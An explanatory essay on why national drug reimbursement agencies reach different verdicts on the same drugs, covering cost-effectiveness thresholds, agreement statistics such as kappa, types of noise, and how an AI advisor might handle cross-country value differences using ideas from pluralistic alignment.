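# Why drug reimbursement agencies disagree, and what it means for AI advisors to institutions with different values

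## How do agencies decide whether to pay for a drug, and where would an AI advisor come in?

Health technology assessment is the work of judging whether a health system should pay for a drug, or how much benefit the drug adds to existing care. In many countries, a public assessment agency does this work and publishes its verdicts. Each verdict covers one drug for one use, and may be a recommendation, a recommendation with restrictions, a refusal or a rating of added benefit.

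Agencies in different countries often reach different decisions about the same drug from the same trials. Some of these differences may reflect priorities that a country has set out in law or published policy. Others may come from price deals, different rules about proof, or inconsistency. The mix of causes matters for the design of AI systems that advise such agencies, because an advisor that has learned from many countries' decisions needs a policy for cases where those countries disagree.

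### Licensing a drug and paying for it

A company can sell a prescription drug only after a regulator has checked its quality, safety and efficacy and granted a licence. According to *Drug approval and early benefit assessment in Germany*, a guide from IQWiG, the German institute that analyses new drugs, a drug can pass by beating a placebo in controlled trials, or by doing no worse than a standard drug that has beaten a placebo. The regulator does not check whether the new drug is better than what doctors already prescribe.

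The payer does ask that, and also considers cost. EUPATI, a European body that teaches patients how drugs reach the market, says the payer judges relative effectiveness and cost, and in some systems also considers affordability, priorities and values. Papadopoulos, Visintin and colleagues (2025) write in *Why drugs fail health technology assessment* that a licence is necessary but no longer sufficient for patients to get a new treatment promptly.

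In Europe the two decisions are made at different levels of government. A company can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for one authorisation that covers the whole European Economic Area, and must do so for new drugs against cancer, diabetes, rare diseases and several other conditions. Since January 2025 an EU regulation has also provided for joint assessments of the clinical evidence, according to EMA's *Health technology assessment bodies*, but regulators and assessment agencies keep separate remits. Each country still makes its own decisions on use, price and reimbursement, so one authorisation can lead to a separate payment decision in every country.

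### The agencies and the force of their verdicts

England's agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). When one of its committees recommends a drug, the health service must normally fund it within three months, according to the committ 

manual (NICE, 2022; last updated March 2026). Scotland has its own agency, the Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC). In Australia, the national Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS) cannot list a new medicine unless the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) recommends it, according to PBS's *Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) Membership*. In Sweden, the board of the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) decides both reimbursement and price for new brand-name drugs, as TLV's *The decision process* explains.

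Canada divides the work among more bodies. According to Health Canada's *Prescription drugs in Canada*, the federal regulator first licenses the drug, and then Canada's Drug Agency, or in Quebec the Institut national d'excellence en santé et en services sociaux (INESSS), judges whether it offers good value for money. An alliance of public drug plans then negotiates the price, and the provinces and territories make the final decision. The plans do not have to follow the recommendations of Canada's Drug Agency, according to PMPRB, the federal board that reviews the prices of patented medicines.

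In France, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS) gives an opinion on the drug. The minister then decides whether to list it, the national union of health insurance funds sets the reimbursement rate, and a pricing committee fixes the price (HAS, 2017). In Germany, two bodies share the judgement itself. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) compares the new drug with established treatment, and the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), through which doctors, hospitals and insurance funds jointly run the system, settles the rating.

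The effect of a refusal therefore varies by country. It blocks listing in Australia, but a Canadian province may fund a drug against its agency's advice.

### A ratio against a threshold

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, agencies in England, Scotland, Sweden, Australia and Canada require evidence of cost-effectiveness, while those in France and Germany concentrate on how much a drug improves on existing treatment.

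To compare benefit with cost across diseases, an agency needs a common unit of health. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY): one year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer life at lower quality, so that two years at half of full health also make one QALY. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, works through a hypothetical patient in a 2026 briefing. Without treatment she would live three more years at a quality of 0.61, which comes to 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs. The gain is 3.02 QALYs. Suppose now that the treatment adds £100,000 to the cost of her care. The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

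£100,000 ÷ 3.02 QALYs ≈ £33,100 per QALY

(A full analysis would also discount future costs and benefits.)

The agency compares this ratio with a threshold, the highest ratio it will normally accept. NICE uses a range, which rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The treatment in the example is above the old range but within the new one, although the patient, the evidence and the price are the same.

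The reasoning behind a threshold is that the health service has a fixed budget, so it cannot spend the same money on a new drug and on other patients. The threshold should therefore represent the health those other patients lose. If the service gives up one QALY elsewhere for every £25,000 it spends, other patients lose 4 QALYs when it funds the £100,000 treatment, and the population loses 0.98 QALYs overall. At £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.86 QALYs and the population gains 0.16 overall. NICE calls this overall gain or loss the net health benefit, and wants its committees to see it at both values when they give some health gains extra weight, for example because a disease is severe.

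NICE acknowledges that it lacks the information about competing programmes needed to set a single maximum, and its committees do not treat either end of the range as an automatic cut-off. Below £25,000, a committee normally bases its decision on the ratio, and if it still refuses the drug, it must cite implausible inputs or an uncertain estimate. Above £25,000, it must consider how certain the ratio is, what benefits the QALY leaves out, and whether the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case on those grounds must be increasingly strong.

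The level of the threshold is also partly a political decision. POST reports that the government raised it under a pharmaceuticals arrangement with the United States, and NICE thinks the government should decide how much to spend on health in a tax-funded service. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* sets out plans to give ministers a limited power to set the core threshold themselves.

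Most countries that calculate ratios have no official figure to compare them with. POST cites a 2026 review of 19 high-income countries, which found that 15 used QALYs in their decisions but only England, Ireland and the Netherlands had a formal, explicit threshold. Sweden's TLV, for instance, considers cost-effectiveness together with two other principles of Swedish health care: people with the most pressing needs should have more of its resources, and all human life has equal value.

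### A rating that feeds price talks

Germany and France start by rating a drug's added benefit, meaning how much better it is than existing care. As IQWiG describes the German procedure, the company sets its own price for the first six months after launch and must submit a dossier comparing the drug with an established treatment. If the evidence shows an added benefit, the G-BA can grade it as minor, considerable or major, and the insurance funds and the company then negotiate a price in light of the grade. A drug with no proven added benefit stays on the market, but in general it may cost no more than standard treatment. That limit can still be high if the standard treatment is under patent.

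France rates drugs in two ways, according to HAS's *Basis of a recommendation*. The first rating, actual clinical benefit, determines whether the national insurance fund pays and how much. The fund pays 65% of the price for a substantial benefit, 30% for a moderate one and 15% for a low one. A drug with insufficient benefit receives an unfavourable opinion. The second rating, clinical added value, runs from level I (major) to level V (no improvement), and a drug at level V can join the reimbursement list only if it makes treatment cheaper. France also considers cost-effectiveness for some drugs. HAS's chart shows that a separate committee gives an opinion on efficiency when a company claims one of the top three levels of added value and the drug would have a significant effect on insurance spending.

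Even if both agencies find a trial equally unconvincing, an English refusal withholds routine funding, while a German finding of no added benefit limits the price of a drug that patients can still get. Anyone who counts both as a "no" will find some disagreements, and miss others, because of how they classified the decisions.

### Assessment and appraisal

Since 1999, NICE has distinguished between assessment, which establishes what the evidence shows, and appraisal, which settles what to do about it (Charlton 2019, *NICE and Fair?*). During assessment, an independent academic group evaluates the clinical evidence, drawing heavily on the company's submission, and usually estimates a cost-effectiveness ratio. An independent committee then carries out the appraisal. It takes the estimate, hears experts, reads the responses to public consultation, considers the social and ethical implications,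 and makes a recommendation. Germany divides the work between IQWiG and the G-BA in a similar way.

Charlton's history of NICE's manuals suggests that assessment involves values as well as facts. In 2004 NICE introduced a "reference case", a standard method for calculating the ratio, which gradually closed questions that committees had once been free to discuss. One was whether to count a drug's effect on economic productivity. In 1999 committees could consider it. In 2001 NICE restricted this to cases where productivity seemed an important part of the benefit, by 2004 it did not normally allow it, and later manuals excluded it. Other things being equal, an agency with such a rule will see less value in a drug that returns people to their jobs than an agency that counts their earnings, and this difference in values will look like a difference in calculation.

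The quality scores used to calculate QALYs raise the same difficulty. NICE uses scores that reflect how the UK public values different states of health, and POST notes that people in different countries value those states differently. The same trial result can therefore yield different numbers of QALYs in different countries, even before any committee considers the drug.

### What an AI advisor would do

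An AI advisor to a reimbursement agency would analyse evidence or draft recommendations, and the agency would still make the decision. During assessment, the advisor might extract results from trial reports, check the company's economic model and recalculate the cost-effectiveness ratio under other assumptions. During appraisal, it might compare the case with the agency's rules and earlier verdicts, then draft a recommendation. The draft would need to give reasons, because NICE, for example, requires its committees to explain each decision by referring to the evidence, the experts' views and the comments they received. Even an advisor that worked only on assessment would apply somebody's values when it chose which costs to count.

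Suppose that five agencies would fund a drug and three would refuse it. An advisor could take one of three approaches:

- **Deferring** means applying the values of the jurisdiction that the advisor serves. If those values lead to a refusal, the advisor drafts a refusal, whatever the other seven agencies think.
- **Averaging** means combining the views of several jurisdictions into one answer. By majority, the advisor drafts a recommendation to fund, and gives the same draft to all eight.
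- **Flagging** means reporting where and why the jurisdictions part. The advisor might trace two of the refusals to a lower threshold and the third to a stricter rule of proof.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have studied a similar problem among individuals and social groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

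Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a specified attribute, such as a value, an ethical framework or a population. Deferring is the institutional version of this. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) extend the idea from persons to organisations. They argue that organisations encode their values in decision policies that differ systematically, and that much of the knowledge behind those policies is tacit. If that holds for assessment agencies, an advisor would need more than an agency's manual to defer to that agency.

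Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Flagging is similar, but besides listing the defensible verdicts, the advisor also explains how the agencies came to differ. Both risk false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which they found language models of the time did poorly.

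Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a given population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give these answers in the same proportions.

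Averaging differs from distributional pluralism because it discards the spread of views. With the agencies split five to three, a distributional model would answer "fund" in five-eighths of its replies and "refuse" in the rest, whereas an averaging advisor would answer "fund" every time. Averaging thresholds of £25,000 and £45,000 likewise gives £35,000, a policy that neither agency has adopted. Averaging is closer to the usual method of training language models on human feedback, which, in the view of Sorensen and colleagues, fits a model to the average preference and treats human variation as noise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises a similar objection but concedes that designers could in principle aggregate feedback in ways that preserve disagreement.

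Distributional pluralism is better suited to describing what agencies do than to drafting a decision for one of them, because an agency would have little use for an advisor whose draft verdict changed from one run to the next. It can mislead even as a description. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which members of one choose option A with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities matches the overall 50-50 split exactly but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. An advisor could similarly reproduce the pooled record of many agencies and misstate the position of the one it serves.

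## How often do agencies disagree about the same drug?

In several large comparisons, agencies disagreed on roughly 40% to 55% of drugs. Some figures are much higher or lower because researchers chose different agencies and sorted the verdicts differently.

Studies usually compare decisions on drug-indication pairs, meaning one drug for one use, since an agency may fund a drug for one cancer and refuse it for another. Nicod and Kanavos (2012), in *Commonalities and differences in HTA outcomes*, studied 287 pairs that agencies in England, Scotland, Sweden, Canada and Australia appraised between 2007 and 2009 ("HTA" stands for health technology assessment). The agencies diverged on 46% of them. Edema, Bilimoria and colleagues (2025), in *HTA Conflicts in Europe*, examined decisions on cancer treatments in England, Scotland, France and Germany from May 2023 to April 2025. Of the 75 treatments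 that more than one agency had reviewed, 31% were approved by every agency that reviewed them, 15% were approved by none, and 55% had mixed results. *What is driving HTA decision-making?* (Maynou and Cairns, 2019) reported even less unanimity, with only one in six evaluations of cancer drugs reaching the same recommendation across six European countries.

These figures are hard to compare, partly because unanimity becomes rarer as the number of agencies grows. If two agencies independently approve 80% of drugs each, they will reach the same verdict 68% of the time. Six such agencies will all agree only 26% of the time, even though any two of them still agree 68% of the time.

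Comparing agencies two at a time avoids this problem. *Disagreement on cancer drug decisions in Europe* (Maynou and Cairns, 2020) does this for 161 cancer drug-indication pairs in nine countries, using decisions from 2002 to 2014. It classes each decision as favourable, favourable with restrictions, or not favourable. It treats France, Germany and Spain separately because decisions there had a different function. Spain's national system, for example, had no formal way to refuse or restrict a drug until the end of 2013. Among the other six countries, agreement between two countries ranged from 19% (Poland and Sweden, with 37 drug-indication pairs in common) to 71% (Portugal and Sweden, with 21).

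The largest collection of recommendations comes from a Polish study, *AOTMiT reimbursement recommendations compared to other HTA agencies* (Mela, Lis and colleagues, 2024). It covers 2,496 recommendations from 12 agencies, including Poland's AOTMiT, on 525 indications that the EMA authorised between 2014 and 2019. Approval rates calculated from its counts range from 26% in Ireland to 89% in England. If those rates held for the drugs that both countries judged, they would disagree on at least 63% of them. But the agencies did not all judge the same drugs. Only one of the 525 indications had a recommendation from all 12 agencies, and England issued 189 recommendations while France issued 441.

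### Correcting for chance

Two agencies that fund most drugs will often agree even if their reasons have nothing in common. Researchers therefore report kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Take an invented sample of 100 drugs:

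| | Agency B funds | Agency B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency A funds** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Agency A refuses** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agencies give the same verdict on 70 drugs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Agency A funds 50% of drugs and agency B funds 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fund 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the drugs and both would refuse 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so chance agreement is 0.50.

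kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Now suppose that each agency funds 95 of the 100 drugs. They both fund 91, both refuse one, and split on the remaining eight. Observed agreement is higher, at 0.92. But chance agreement is now (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905, and kappa falls:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

With so many approvals, kappa depends almost entirely on how many of each agency's five refusals are for the same drugs. It is also very unstable, and would rise to 0.37 if the agencies shared two refusals instead of one.

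In the European cancer data, Maynou and Cairns found that France and Spain agreed on 86% of 123 pairs, but their kappa was only 0.14. England and Scotland agreed on just 64% of 80 pairs but had a kappa of 0.47, the highest in the study, because both agencies often restricted or refused drugs, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. Portugal and Germany agreed on all five of their shared pairs. Both had approved everything, so chance agreement was 1 and kappa could not be calculated because the formula divided by zero.

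So a low kappa between two lenient systems is weak evidence that they judge drugs differently, because there may be too few refusals to tell. The verbal labels for kappa also depend on the scale. A kappa of 0.47 is "moderate" on the traditional scale but "weak" on a stricter one proposed for health care, and Maynou and Cairns give both labels.

Mela and colleagues handled the skew with an adjusted kappa. With two possible verdicts, this version fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. The two invented examples would score 0.40 and 0.84. On this measure, the Scottish and Canadian agencies each aligned with nine others, and the Irish agency aligned with none. The adjustment removes the paradox, but it no longer discounts the agreement that high approval rates would produce by chance, so two agencies that approved every drug without reading the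 evidence would score a perfect 1.

### England and Germany since 2020

*A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers 171 cancer drug-indication pairs that both NICE and Germany's G-BA assessed between January 2020 and June 2025. NICE gave a positive recommendation, sometimes with conditions, in 155 cases (91%). The G-BA found an added benefit in 101 (59%). The agencies differed on 66 pairs (39%).

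These totals imply that both agencies rated 95 pairs positively and 10 negatively. NICE alone rated 60 positively, and the G-BA alone six. They therefore agreed on 61% of pairs, but chance alone would produce 57% agreement. Kappa is only about 0.09, so the German rating hardly helps to predict the English verdict.

He and colleagues also found that the odds of disagreement were about a quarter as high when the evidence came from a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the new drug (odds ratio 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.52). They suggest that differences in evaluation methods matter less when the evidence is strong.

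Agreement between the agencies is associated with randomised trials, but the association seems to come mainly from the G-BA's decisions. In the paper's own counts, NICE was positive about 91% of drugs with randomised evidence and 90% of those without it, while the G-BA found an added benefit for 67% and 27% respectively. Because NICE approved nearly every drug in this sample, the agencies agreed more when the G-BA was more favourable. The association may not hold for two agencies that both refuse many drugs.

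The results on risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a trial distorted its findings, are harder to use because they conflict. The paper's abstract associates a low risk with agreement, but its results section associates it with much higher odds of disagreement (odds ratio 4.72).

### Different categories, different rates

A German finding of no added benefit counts as a "no" in both the 39% and the kappa of 0.09, although it limits only the drug's price. *A Comparison of Reimbursement Recommendations by European HTA Agencies* (Allen, Liberti and colleagues, 2017) compared verdicts on 102 new drugs that the EMA approved from 2008 to 2012, and instead coded every German verdict as "reimbursed", whatever the rating. With that coding, Germany agreed with both France and Belgium on at least 88% of shared drugs. Edema and colleagues, who did not treat every German assessment as an approval, found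 that NICE and Germany's IQWiG agreed on only 37% of the cancer treatments they had both reviewed. The samples and partner countries also differ, so the coding does not explain the whole gap, but it can clearly change the measured agreement a lot.

Finer categories also produce more disagreement. Costa, Advinha and Martins (2026), in *Assessing cross-country agreement in HTA ratings*, compared Portuguese and French ratings of added benefit for 75 innovative medicines, after mapping the Portuguese grades onto the French scale. The two countries gave the same grade to only 31% of the medicines, but were within one grade for 75%. Ordinary kappa was 0.03, because it counts a one-grade difference as complete disagreement. A weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps much more than small ones, was 0.25.

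Costa and colleagues interpret this as broadly aligned assessments, with some countries grading more generously than others. That interpretation may be too favourable, because two agencies can stay within one grade of each other without much common judgement if most ratings fall in neighbouring grades, and 0.25 is still low.

Agreement on added benefit can be considerably better. Sacchi, Carmini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty in oncology*, compared Italian, French and German ratings for 166 cancer indications and found kappas between 0.48 and 0.66. All three agencies were rating a drug's benefit, so the comparison is fairer than one between a benefit rating and a funding decision.

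### Counting the same verdicts four ways

The clearest evidence on procedure comes from Vreman, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in Health Technology Assessment Recommendations Among European Jurisdictions*. They took 27 drugs that the EMA had approved conditionally, which means on early evidence and with a duty on the company to supply more. For these drugs they collected 92 recommendations from England and Wales, Scotland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, covering 34 indications. They then calculated the share of negative verdicts four times, adding one element of procedure each time:

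1. **Clinical judgement only.** They used each agency's first assessment of how the drug compared with existing treatment. Any added benefit, even a minor one, counted as positive, and no added benefit counted as negative.
2. **Later and missing submissions.** The agency's latest verdict replaced its first. Refusals also counted if the agency issued them because the company had sent no dossier.
3. **Cost-effectiveness.** A drug that had passed on clinical grounds could now fail on cost.
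4. **Price deals.** A verdict that came with a price agreement, or that led to a limit on the price, now counted as "restricted" and no longer as negative.

In England and Wales, 4% of verdicts were negative on clinical grounds, and the second count gave the same figure. The share of negative verdicts rose to 50% when cost-effectiveness was included, then fell to 14% when price deals were also included.

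Scotland's share started at 7%. Its agency issues a refusal when a company does not submit a dossier, and including these cases raised the share to 21%, although the change was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Adding cost-effectiveness then raised it to 71%.

In France and Germany, the third count changed nothing because neither country had cost-effectiveness assessments for these drugs. In the fourth, negative verdicts fell from 31% to 3% in France and from 34% to zero in Germany. The Dutch results did not change significantly at any point, perhaps because the sample was small.

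The shares also depend on whether the total includes indications that an agency never assessed:

| Jurisdiction | Element added | Negative share of all indications | Negative share of assessed indications |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Cost-effectiveness | 4% → 50% | 7% → 100% |
| England and Wales | Price deals | 50% → 14% | 100% → 29% |
| Scotland | Cost-effectiveness | 21% → 71% | 24% → 80% |
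| France | Price deals | 31% → 3% | 32% → 4% |
| Germany | Price deals | 34% → 0% | 92% → 0% |

So before price deals, Germany can appear to reject either a third of these drugs or nearly all of them. Germany had assessed only seven of the 27, while France had assessed 26.

The ranking of countries also changes when cost-effectiveness is considered. England and Wales, along with Scotland, go from having the fewest negative verdicts on clinical grounds alone to having the most. Someone could therefore use the same 27 drugs to argue that NICE is lenient or that it is harsh.

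The final count combines changes in agencies' decisions with changes in how their ratings were classified. In England and Wales, price negotiations took place during the appraisal, and a lower price could turn a refusal into an acceptance. In France and Germany, the ratings stayed the same, but Vreman and colleagues reclassified those that lead to lower prices, which is why Germany's figure fell to zero. Both adjustments bring the figures closer to what patients can get.

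Conditionally approved drugs have unusually thin evidence, and Vreman and colleagues warn against using the percentages from their study to correct other studies. Their result still means that the headline figures can't be taken at face value, because the share of refusals in one jurisdiction rose more than tenfold while the clinical judgements stayed the same.

### Timing and the order of steps

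How agencies compare can also depend on which appraisals a researcher counts. *A comparative study of drug listing recommendations and the decision-making process* (Salas-Vega, Bertling and Mossialos, 2016) followed 43 drugs through appraisals in Australia, England, the Netherlands and Sweden. Australia's PBAC recommended listing in 46% of first appraisals but 84% of the latest ones, while the rate for England's NICE rose only from 69% to 75%. Australia therefore appears stricter than England in the first appraisals but more generous in the latest.

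An early refusal in Australia may be more like an opening position in a negotiation than a final decision. A company can resubmit as often as it likes when it has new information, and the PBAC can defer a drug while talks about its cost continue. The PBAC considered sorafenib for kidney cancer four times between 2006 and 2013.

Salas-Vega and colleagues also found that two agencies generally agreed more when they appraised a drug closer together in time. This may be because agencies working years apart see different evidence or prices. But agreement generally fell between first and last appraisals, so repeated review does not by itself increase agreement.

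*Do HTA agencies stick to their ICER thresholds?* (Alani, Mills and Kanavos, 2026) examined 376 submissions from 2020 to 2025. Among drugs with an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) above the usual threshold, Canada's agency gave a positive recommendation to 82%, compared with 48% for NICE and 29% for the PBAC. Alani and colleagues caution that many of the Canadian approvals may depend on a later discount, because price negotiations follow the agency's recommendation. The difference may therefore overstate Canada's willingness to pay.

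Ireland, by contrast, may look stricter than it is. Allen and colleagues list "not recommended at submitted price" as one of its agency's standard conclusions, and they counted it as a refusal. If other researchers did the same, some of Ireland's apparent strictness comes from recording the start of a price negotiation as its outcome.

### What a raw disagreement rate can show

A raw disagreement rate doesn't show why agencies disagree, but it is useful for limited purposes. Companies can use it to see how often agencies respond differently to the same dossier. If researchers code the verdicts by access, patients can use it to see how often getting a drug depends on which country they live in.

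In *Same evidence, different decision?*, Rajput, Kalakota and colleagues (2026) compared recent drug appraisals in England and Canada. Most of the verdicts aligned, but NICE rejected trastuzumab deruxtecan for a type of breast cancer and pralsetinib for a type of lung cancer because it found them too expensive even after a discount. Canada's agency supported both on condition that the price came down. Both agencies objected to the price, and their verdicts differed partly because they had different options for responding to it and partly because England has a lower threshold.

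The decisions were reversed for two lung cancer drugs, tepotinib and sotorasib. England funded tepotinib routinely and sotorasib through a special fund for cancer drugs, while Canada reimbursed neither. The agencies disagreed about the evidence. NICE accepted studies without a direct comparison group, while the Canadian agency thought the advantage over standard care was unproven. A raw count of disagreements counts all four drugs equally, whatever caused the disagreement. Separating the causes requires reading the agencies' reasoning for each drug, as Nicod later did for ten drugs for rare diseases.

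Agreement can mislead in the same way. Two refusals count as a match even if one agency doubted the trial and the other accepted it but found the price too high. Comparing agencies also can't measure noise, because that would require the same agency to judge the same case again under the same rules. Edema and colleagues report that IQWiG changed its position in 38% of the cases where it issued several decisions on one treatment, but new data or a different group of patients could explain those changes.

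Excluding every procedural difference from the count may also understate the true disagreement, because some of those differences are matters of principle. Vreman and colleagues point out that societies' values have shaped the procedures themselves. Germany's decision to rate benefit without calculating a cost per QALY, for example, sets what its agencies must decide, but it is also a choice about how much cost should matter.

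Vreman and colleagues say that models that predict verdicts should account for agencies' procedures and how they judge evidence. The same applies to an AI advisor that learns from past decisions. If its training data contained only drugs and verdicts, it could mistake Canada's sequence of steps for generosity and Australia's first refusals for settled policy. The data would also need to include the price each agency considered, whether the company had applied before, and what question the agency had to answer.

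## What would show that a disagreement is principled rather than noise?

Suppose country A has published a threshold of £50,000 per QALY and country B one of £20,000, and both countries' agencies agree that a new drug costs £33,100 per QALY gained. Country A's agency funds the drug and country B's refuses it. Anyone who knew these figures could have predicted both decisions, and neither agency has made a mistake. The disagreement is principled because each decision follows from values the country had already declared.

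Few real disagreements are so tidy. To count as principled, a difference should meet three conditions:

1. A body entitled to set values for the jurisdiction, such as a parliament, a minister or an agency acting under its legal powers, declared the value before the case arose.
2. The agency applies the value to like cases alike.
3. Applying each jurisdiction's values to the same agreed facts reproduces both verdicts.

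### Applying the test

An agency's declared rules can be hard to find. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK's National Institute* (Charlton, 2021) compared the statement of principles that NICE published in 2020 with the methods NICE was using. Three of the four rules that committees used for ethically difficult cases were largely missing from the statement. One of the three in effect raised the threshold to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended life by at least three months in people with less than two years to live. Another set it at £100,000 or more for some drugs for very rare diseases. These rules count as declared because they were part of NICE's methods, but someone who read only the statement of principles would have been unable to explain many approvals.

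A declared value must also be specific enough to settle a case. In *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) coded 20 NICE policy documents and found 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more detailed standards. Fairness, one of the seven values, is compatible with both funding a drug and refusing it, so it can't settle the case. More specific commitments can conflict. Charlton and DiStefano found tension between NICE's concern for innovation and its other commitments. A committee could cite innovation to fund a drug or cost-effectiveness to refuse it. Unless the agency has also declared how to weigh the two, its values don't determine the verdict.

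Broad appeals to national priorities have the same problem. Salas-Vega and colleagues attributed some of the disagreement between Australia, England, the Netherlands and Sweden to domestic priorities. But all four countries claimed to consider the severity of the disease, health needs and the availability of other treatments. Priorities that all four share cannot explain why they disagree. Differences in how much weight each country gives those priorities could, but someone would have to show that the countries had declared those weights.

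Agencies often disagree about the facts too. Salas-Vega and colleagues found that when two agencies had published cost-effectiveness ratios for the same drug, the ratios were similar in only 40% to 60% of cases. When the ratios differ, an analyst can apply both countries' values to one ratio and then to the other. If the disagreement disappears each time, it came from the estimates, not the values.

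In the study, NICE approved all 27 drugs with a ratio below $45,000 per QALY, 93% of the 14 between $45,000 and $60,000, 67% of the six between $60,000 and $75,000, and 25% of the 24 above that. The top of NICE's normal range was then £30,000, or roughly $47,000, so that range reproduces the approvals in the lowest group but not most of the others. The rule for people near the end of life could explain some approvals up to about $78,000. Another declared reason would have to explain any approval well above that level.

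Analysts can also try to reproduce an agency's decisions from several factors at once. In *Can MCDA informed AI improve consistency in HTA decisions*, Holmes took the main factors from NICE's website and guidelines, used decision-analysis software to weight them, and compared the software's recommendations with NICE's real ones. A match is good evidence of principle only if the weights come from declared policy. If an analyst adjusts the weights until they fit past decisions, the model may reproduce the agency's inconsistencies along with its values.

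### Reasons written after the verdict

The reasons an agency publishes with a verdict are weak evidence that its declared values produced the verdict, because the committee would normally have written reasons for the opposite verdict too. If committees wrote a convincing rationale for 95% of their principled verdicts and 90% of their noisy ones, reading a convincing rationale would raise the odds that a verdict was principled by only about 6% (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

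The committee may be sincere. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist explains that intuition creates coherent stories by stripping away complexity and contradiction, and that this coherence makes people confident. He was talking about executives who trust their gut, but a committee that must defend a close decision in a public document may do something similar.

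A rationale is more useful when it implies how the agency should decide later cases. If a committee refuses a drug because three extra months of life are too small a gain for the price, researchers can check whether it also refuses the next drug that offers the same gain at the same price to similar patients.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgements. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says "unwanted" is very important because variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable. Kahneman's typical case is an organisation that wants to speak with one voice and employs people who should be interchangeable. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%,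 but they varied by about 55%.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the book's three types of noise. Level noise means some judges are stricter than others whatever the case. Pattern noise means judges respond differently to particular cases, and so may rank the same cases in a different order. Occasion noise means the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day.

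An invented example shows all three. Committees give each of three drugs a score out of 10 for the strength of the case for funding it, and a score of 5 or more is enough for funding.

| | Cancer drug | Diabetes drug | Eye drug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee A** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| **Committee B** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Committee C** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **Committee A, a month later** | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

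Committee B ranks the drugs in the same order as committee A but scores each one two points lower. Because of this level difference, B refuses the diabetes drug that A funds. Committee C is as generous as A on average but ranks the drugs in the opposite order, and this pattern difference leads A and C to disagree about the cancer drug and the eye drug. A month later, committee A reverses its own verdict on the eye drug with no new evidence, which is occasion noise.

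In the book's mathematics, these components add up as squares. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls the rest stable pattern noise and attributes it to judges weighing the criteria differently.

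If A, B and C are committees of one agency, all the differences in the table are noise, because the agency has one set of rules and patients' access to a drug should not depend on which committee considered it. If they are the agencies of three countries, B's lower scores may follow from a lower declared threshold, and C's ranking from a declared priority for preventing blindness. A's change of mind is noise either way, because no country wants its verdicts to depend on the month a committee meets.

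This extension to countries goes beyond the book. When Nesterak asked about differences between countries and cultures, Kahneman said it was a good question but he had no answer.

Statistics alone cannot show whether a difference between judges is noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found large differences between research assessors, which often reflected systematic differences in how they weighted the criteria. Such differences are noise within a single assessment system, but the same statistical pattern between two national agencies could reflect public policy. Hesselberg and colleagues, who analysed reviews from four Norwegian research funders, likewise caution that their measure cannot separate justified from unjustified disagreement.

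### How much disagreement noise can produce

Imagine two agencies with identical values, so that they would always agree if neither ever slipped. Each departs from its own settled view on a share p of drugs, independently of the other, and there are only two possible verdicts. The agencies disagree when exactly one of them departs. If both depart, they reach the same wrong verdict and appear to agree. The probability of disagreement is therefore:

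p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Share of drugs on which each agency departs from its settled view | Disagreement between the agencies |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 42% |
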